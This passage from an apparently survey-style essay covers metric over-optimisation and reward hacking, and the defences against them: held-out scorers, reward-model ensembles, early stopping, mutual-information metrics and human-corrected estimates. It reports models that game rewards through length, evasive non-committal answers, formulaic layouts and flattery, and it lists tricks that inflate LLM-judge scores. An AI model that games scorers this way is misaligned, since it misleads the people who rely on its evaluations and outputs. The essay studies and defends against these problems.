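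Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a strong case in which quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly on low-quality outputs. For one setting of the error's distribution, outputs that score above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025. Lighter tails make quality fall faster in this example, so the damage depends on the link between error and quality as well as on the tail.

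These categories describe what happens when optimisation continues without limit, but developers always stop at some point. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning predicts harm that eventually grows without limit, but only after a long period of improvement.

### Will the difficulty persist?

The proofs show that any inexact metric will overstate the quality of what it selects, and that no imperfect reward is safe for every possible change to a model. They don't show that every metric will stop agreeing with people once developers optimise it, or that quality has to fall. Proving that quality must fall requires further assumptions, such as a fixed proxy, real trade-offs and optimisation without limit.

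The evidence that quality does fall comes from experience, and examples keep appearing in new fields. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features. On 84 held-out examples, the reward rose but correctness did not. The answers became longer, contained more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. The paper proves that avoiding a conclusion is the best strategy for any such reward that doesn't penalise it.

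Past cases are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers have more reason to publish a striking failure than an uneventful success. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings to see whether optimising them would lead to reward hacking. Even with proxies made for this purpose, it did so in only five of the nine. That proportion can't be applied to metrics in general, because the proxies were built for the test.

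Even if nobody optimised for a metric, disagreement between people would be a reason to expect difficulty, because a single score can't satisfy two people who want different things. Standards also change. Translation researchers replaced crowd ratings with expert marking, and GenEval came to agree less with human judgement because image generators improved. A metric that perfectly reproduced the judgements of 2020 would still need new human data today.

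Optimising for a metric has often improved what people get, though, which is a good reason not to be pessimistic. Examples include translations chosen with BLEURT, pictures chosen with PickScore and summaries from models trained on human feedback. Metrics can also improve after a failure, as in the move from measuring word overlap to measuring meaning that Gehrmann describes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that limited optimisation is safe under certain conditions. Their robot does no harm if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react, each step is an improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

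*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the power of the optimiser. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little information the designers can provide, some proxy improves on present outcomes if they limit the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

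The opposing case shows convincingly that developers can often avoid harm, but it is less convincing about the need for human judgement. To update a proxy, people have to know what currently matters most, and to stop optimising at the right point, they have to know where real quality peaks. They can't learn either from the score they are optimising.

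## Metric designs meant to resist gaming

Some repairs, such as length control for LLM judges, style control on Arena and the FDr⁶ average for images, each suit one kind of metric. Others work with almost any metric. Developers can check a model with a scorer that wasn't used to train it, combine several scorers, stop optimising early, choose a metric that is harder to inflate, or keep collecting human judgements.

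### Separate scorers for training and checking

The simplest defence is to train on one scorer and judge the result with another. Gehrmann argues for a similar separation between the fields that study metrics and reward models. He wants them to share methods and data standards but not merge. A scorer can match human preferences on common inputs but diverge on rare ones, and a merged field might settle on a few benchmarks that everyone optimises. He also thinks metrics researchers should switch to better metrics as they appear, as reward-model researchers already do, instead of keeping outdated defaults.

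*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of separate scorers. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic divided their human comparisons into two sets and trained a reward model on each. They used the first model to train an assistant and the second to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the assistant moved away from its starting point.

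The protection is weaker if the two scorers share errors. Let the training score be $G+S+E_1$ and the held-out score $G+S+E_2$, where $G$ is quality, $S$ is an error common to both scorers, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors specific to each. If all four are independent and follow bell curves, outputs with a training score $m$ points above average have these expected values:

$$\mathbb E[G\mid m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{V}\,m,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{held-out score}\mid m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(S)}{V}\,m$$

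Here $V$ is the variance of the training score. Suppose $G$ has a variance of 1, and $S$ and $E_1$ each have a variance of 0.5. Outputs with a training score 2 points above average are then really 1 point above average, but they score 1.5 points above average on the held-out evaluator, so using it removes only half of the overstatement. If the scorers shared all their errors, it would remove none.

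Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models have in common. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

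Reward models disagreed much more about optimised outputs than about unoptimised ones. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, other reward models built on the same pretrained model overrated its choice, while those built on different pretrained models scored it significantly lower. Larger models did not close this gap. A held-out evaluator therefore protects less against gaming if it starts from the same pretrained model as the training scorer. The two reward models at Anthropic came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between them may have understated the problem.

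Eisenstein and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones, so they also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Even a well-chosen held-out evaluator stops being independent once developers use it to choose which training run to keep.

### Ensembles and cautious scoring

An ensemble combines several reward models during optimisation, in the hope that an output which fools one of them will not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The first takes their mean $\bar r$, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

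$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

An invented example with $\lambda=0.5$ shows the difference:

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reply | 3.0, 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| Reply that exploits one model | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −0.52 |

The mean favours the bad reply because of a single faulty score, while the two cautious methods favour the sound one.

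Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained five smaller reward models on its labels and, in one version, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 replies per request, neither cautious method showed any over-optimisation, but averaging the five models' scores did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

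In a harder test, using reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation over 3,000 steps of PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which substantially lowered the final quality. The experiments treated the large reward model as the truth throughout, so these results are not evidence about flaws in people's own choices.

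Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. With Bradley–Terry training, all of a reward model's scores for a request can be shifted by a constant that differs between models, so the lowest or median score in an ensemble means little. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

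Their ensembles of five reward models beat single ones, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained in both kinds because all the members made the same mistake. Summarisers became too brief when optimised for factual accuracy and too wordy when optimised for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. Both cautious methods rely on disagreement between members to detect errors, so they miss any error that all the members share.

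Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less, in which three small scoring layers share one network. After long training with PPO, this design did about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that ensembles resist reward hacking better if their members differ in small sets of weights added throughout the network than if they differ only in the final layer. Both designs keep the shared pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a weakness.

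### Stopping before quality falls

Developers can also keep a single proxy and limit how far they optimise it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward is then a linear function of the point, so every reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

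At first, training can move the point straight in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a boundary, because no policy can take an action more than 100% of the time. It then has to move along the boundary, which turns it away from the proxy's direction, and each further boundary turns it more. At some stage the true reward may start to fall.

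Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at an angle $\phi$ from the proxy's direction is then at most $\phi+\theta$ from the true one, and it can lower the true reward only if this sum exceeds 90°. The developer doesn't know the true reward but can measure $\phi$, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\phi$. The rule is to stop before the first step for which:

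$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward of policy $\pi_i$, $\eta_i$ is the policy's point, and $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If $\theta$ is 30°, the developer stops when the proxy's rate of gain drops below half its maximum. If $\theta$ is 10°, the threshold is 17% of the maximum.

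If $\theta$ is large enough to include the true reward, the rule guarantees that optimisation stops before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, although most of those rewards would have kept rising.

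If the developer sets $\theta$ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Estimating $\theta$ requires knowledge of the true reward, for example from expert judgement. The rule also depends on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For large systems, estimating this takes a lot of computation and gives imprecise results. Unlike ensembles, the rule has a proof, but Karwowski and colleagues tested it only where they could calculate the true reward exactly.

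### Metrics that measure shared information

In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues look for metrics that writers have no reason to game. They propose three tests for metrics that compare an answer with a reference. First, the score should correlate with human ratings, which is the usual test. Second, the score should fall when information is lost, as when someone deletes every other sentence or reverses a review's verdict. Third, manipulation shouldn't raise the score, whether someone rephrases the answer, adds empty sentences or exaggerates its claims. A metric that gave every answer the same score would pass the third test but fail the second.

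Their preferred metrics estimate the mutual information between the answer and the reference, which is how much one tells you about the other. One version is:

$$I(X;Y)=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\big|\,p(x,y)-p(x)\,p(y)\,\big|$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that answer $x$ and reference $y$ occur for the same task, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Mutual information is hard to inflate because, by the data-processing inequality, rewriting an answer without access to the reference or any new information about the task can't raise it.

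No one can calculate this quantity exactly for texts, so Xu and colleagues estimate it. Their new metric splits the reference into separate statements and asks a language model whether the answer supports each one. It does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and compares the results.

Suppose a review of a scientific paper supports 4 of 10 statements in the matching reference and 1 of 10 in the unrelated one. Its simplified score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the writer adds generic praise that supports two more statements in each reference, the score is still 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Adding a specific criticism that appears only in the matching reference would raise the score.

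The theorem applies to the true mutual information, so estimation errors leave some room for gaming. If the average estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, manipulation can raise the average score by at most $2\varepsilon$. The error bound must also hold for manipulated texts, but a language model may make larger errors on the unusual texts that heavy optimisation produces.

Xu and colleagues used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on four of the datasets, then the number of failed tests. GEM and TVD-MI are earlier metrics based on mutual information.

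| Metric | Peer review 1 | Peer review 2 | Summaries | Medical answers | Missed losses of information (of 37) | Successful manipulations (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.452 | 0.208 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
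| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |

The LLM judges had the highest correlations with human ratings, but most of the manipulations raised their scores, while none raised the new metric's scores. The choice of model doesn't explain this difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as an ordinary judge and none when it answered the questions for the new metric.

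The new metric resists gaming, but on summaries and the first set of peer reviews, its correlation with human ratings was less than half that of the best LLM judge. Xu and colleagues call the correlation competitive, which is fair for medical answers. A developer who wanted to rank honest summaries would do better with an LLM judge.

The count of successful manipulations should also be interpreted with some caution. A metric passes if its score doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so it can pass when random variation in the language model's answers hides a small rise. Some of the judges' failures may be reasonable, since a reorganised review can be easier to read. On one set of conference reviews, rephrasing raised the scores from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

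The effect was larger when a language model wrote new medical answers from little more than the question. The same two judges scored these answers more than one standard deviation above the originals, although the researchers had meant them to contain less information. The new answers were fluent and on topic, so some may have been good, but a judge that scores them so highly gives a writer little reason to look up the details.

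Mutual-information metrics need a reference, so they don't suit requests without one. They also measure information, not qualities such as kindness. Xu and colleagues tested only a fixed list of manipulations. They leave two harder tests to future work, in which an adversary searches for new manipulations or a developer trains a model on the metric.

### Building metrics from fresh judgements

Developers can replace a metric that has stopped agreeing with people if a new one takes little enough effort to build. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building one that needs only about 80 outputs with human feedback, such as ratings or a thumbs-up.

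A language model first proposes criteria and rubrics for the task, which become instructions for LLM judges. The method then adds suitable candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics and keeps the 30 that look most relevant. A regression finds the combination of scores that best predicts the human feedback, and the five metrics with the most weight form the final measure. The developer also gets a report on what each metric contributes and can remove any whose match with the feedback looks accidental.

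With Qwen3-32B as the language model, the resulting metrics agreed with people better than all the alternatives, including an ordinary LLM judge, on five tasks. The agreement was still modest, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.145 for code suggestions to 0.382 for product descriptions. If there were no ties, the metrics would order about 57% and 69% of pairs correctly at these values. With GPT-4o-mini, tau for travel plans was −0.034, no better than chance.

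Ryan and colleagues also tested their method's metrics as an optimisation target. They built metrics from the successes and failures of an airline customer-service agent on 25 simulated tasks, then had an optimiser rewrite the agent's prompt to raise its score. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising for actual success gave 68%, a difference well within the margin of error. The metrics therefore still worked as a proxy for success when optimised, but the test was small and the optimisation pressure was mild, because the optimiser could change the prompt but not the model.

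Small samples also make accidental correlations more likely. In the airline experiment, the method dropped two of the five metrics because their weights were negative. Metrics built with one language model work less well with another, so developers have to rebuild them when they change the judge model. Ryan and colleagues did not rebuild a metric after optimising for it, so it's unknown whether rebuilding would keep it in agreement with people.

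Developers who train reward models can collect new comparisons during training for the same purpose. In the earlier example, a reward model learned from short replies to favour length, although quality peaks at 200 words. If training then produces replies of 150 to 250 words, the reward model scores a 250-word reply 8 points higher than a 150-word one, while people find the two equally good. New comparisons of such replies correct the reward model's scores for the lengths that training now produces.

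The case for repeatedly collecting new data rests mostly on reasoning, not experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated the benefit but did not test it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to ask for more information about the true reward, but leave most of that work for later. New data also can't correct a flaw that people like. OpenAI had a steady supply of new thumbs-up ratings for ChatGPT, and said they contributed to the model's flattery.

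### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

Another approach is to keep an imperfect metric and measure its error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines automatic predictions for many items with human labels for a few. Its confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, but in the original version, poor predictions could make them wider than intervals from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixed this with a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how useful the predictions are.

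Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to compare two translation systems. For each source sentence, let $h$ be the difference between the systems' human scores and $m$ the difference between their metric scores. The estimated lead of one system over the other is:

$$\hat\delta=\lambda\,\bar m_{\text{unrated}}+\big(\bar h_{\text{rated}}-\lambda\,\bar m_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

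Suppose a team has trained a new system to score well on a metric. On 10,000 sentences without human ratings, the new system leads the old one by an average of 6 points on the metric. On another 100 sentences, chosen at random and rated by people, its average lead is 2 points in the human ratings and 7 on the metric. From sentence to sentence, the human difference has a standard deviation of 20 points and the metric difference 24, and their correlation is 0.6. The best weight is then about 0.5, so the estimated lead is 0.5 × 6 + (2 − 0.5 × 7), or 1.5 points.

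| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 6.0 | ±0.5 |
| Human ratings alone | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| Both combined | 1.5 | ±3.1 |

The metric alone gives a precise answer that is probably wrong. The combined estimate is slightly below the human one because, by the metric, the 100 rated sentences happened to suit the new system better than the rest. If training had inflated every metric score by another 5 points, both metric averages would rise by 5 and the combined estimate would stay the same.

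When there are far more unrated sentences than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between $h$ and $m$. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, so 64 ratings with the metric are about as informative as 100 without it. Saving half would require a correlation of 0.71. Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by the average of this square over all pairs of systems, as a measure of how much human work each metric saves. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can be useful if it does so consistently. In their tests on six WMT datasets, combining a metric with human ratings required fewer ratings than human evaluation alone.

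Optimisation may weaken the correlation and so reduce the saving, but it does not bias the estimate as long as people rate a random sample of the new system's own outputs. Every new system therefore needs new ratings. Because the method corrects an average, it is suitable for comparing systems but not for choosing the best single output or training a model. It also treats the human ratings as correct, so a system that wins approval through flattery would still rank higher.

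### How hard researchers have tested each defence

Only some of these defences have faced strong optimisation.

| Defence | Hardest test described here | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluators and ensembles | Best of 12,500 replies, and reinforcement learning | Larger reward models and a general language model |
| Early stopping | Full optimisation in small simulated worlds | The known true reward |
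| Mutual-information metrics | A fixed list of rewritten texts | Human ratings, for the original texts only |
| AutoMetrics | Rewriting an agent's prompt | Success on simulated tasks |
| Repeated comparisons | A calculation | No one |
| Prediction-powered inference | Comparisons of translation systems | Human ratings |

In these studies, people did not judge the results for the defences that faced the strongest optimisation, and the defences that were compared with human ratings were not used as optimisation targets. A model trained against an ensemble of reward models might score well on a larger reward model and still produce replies that people dislike. A metric that resists known tricks might also fail against a model trained to find new ones.
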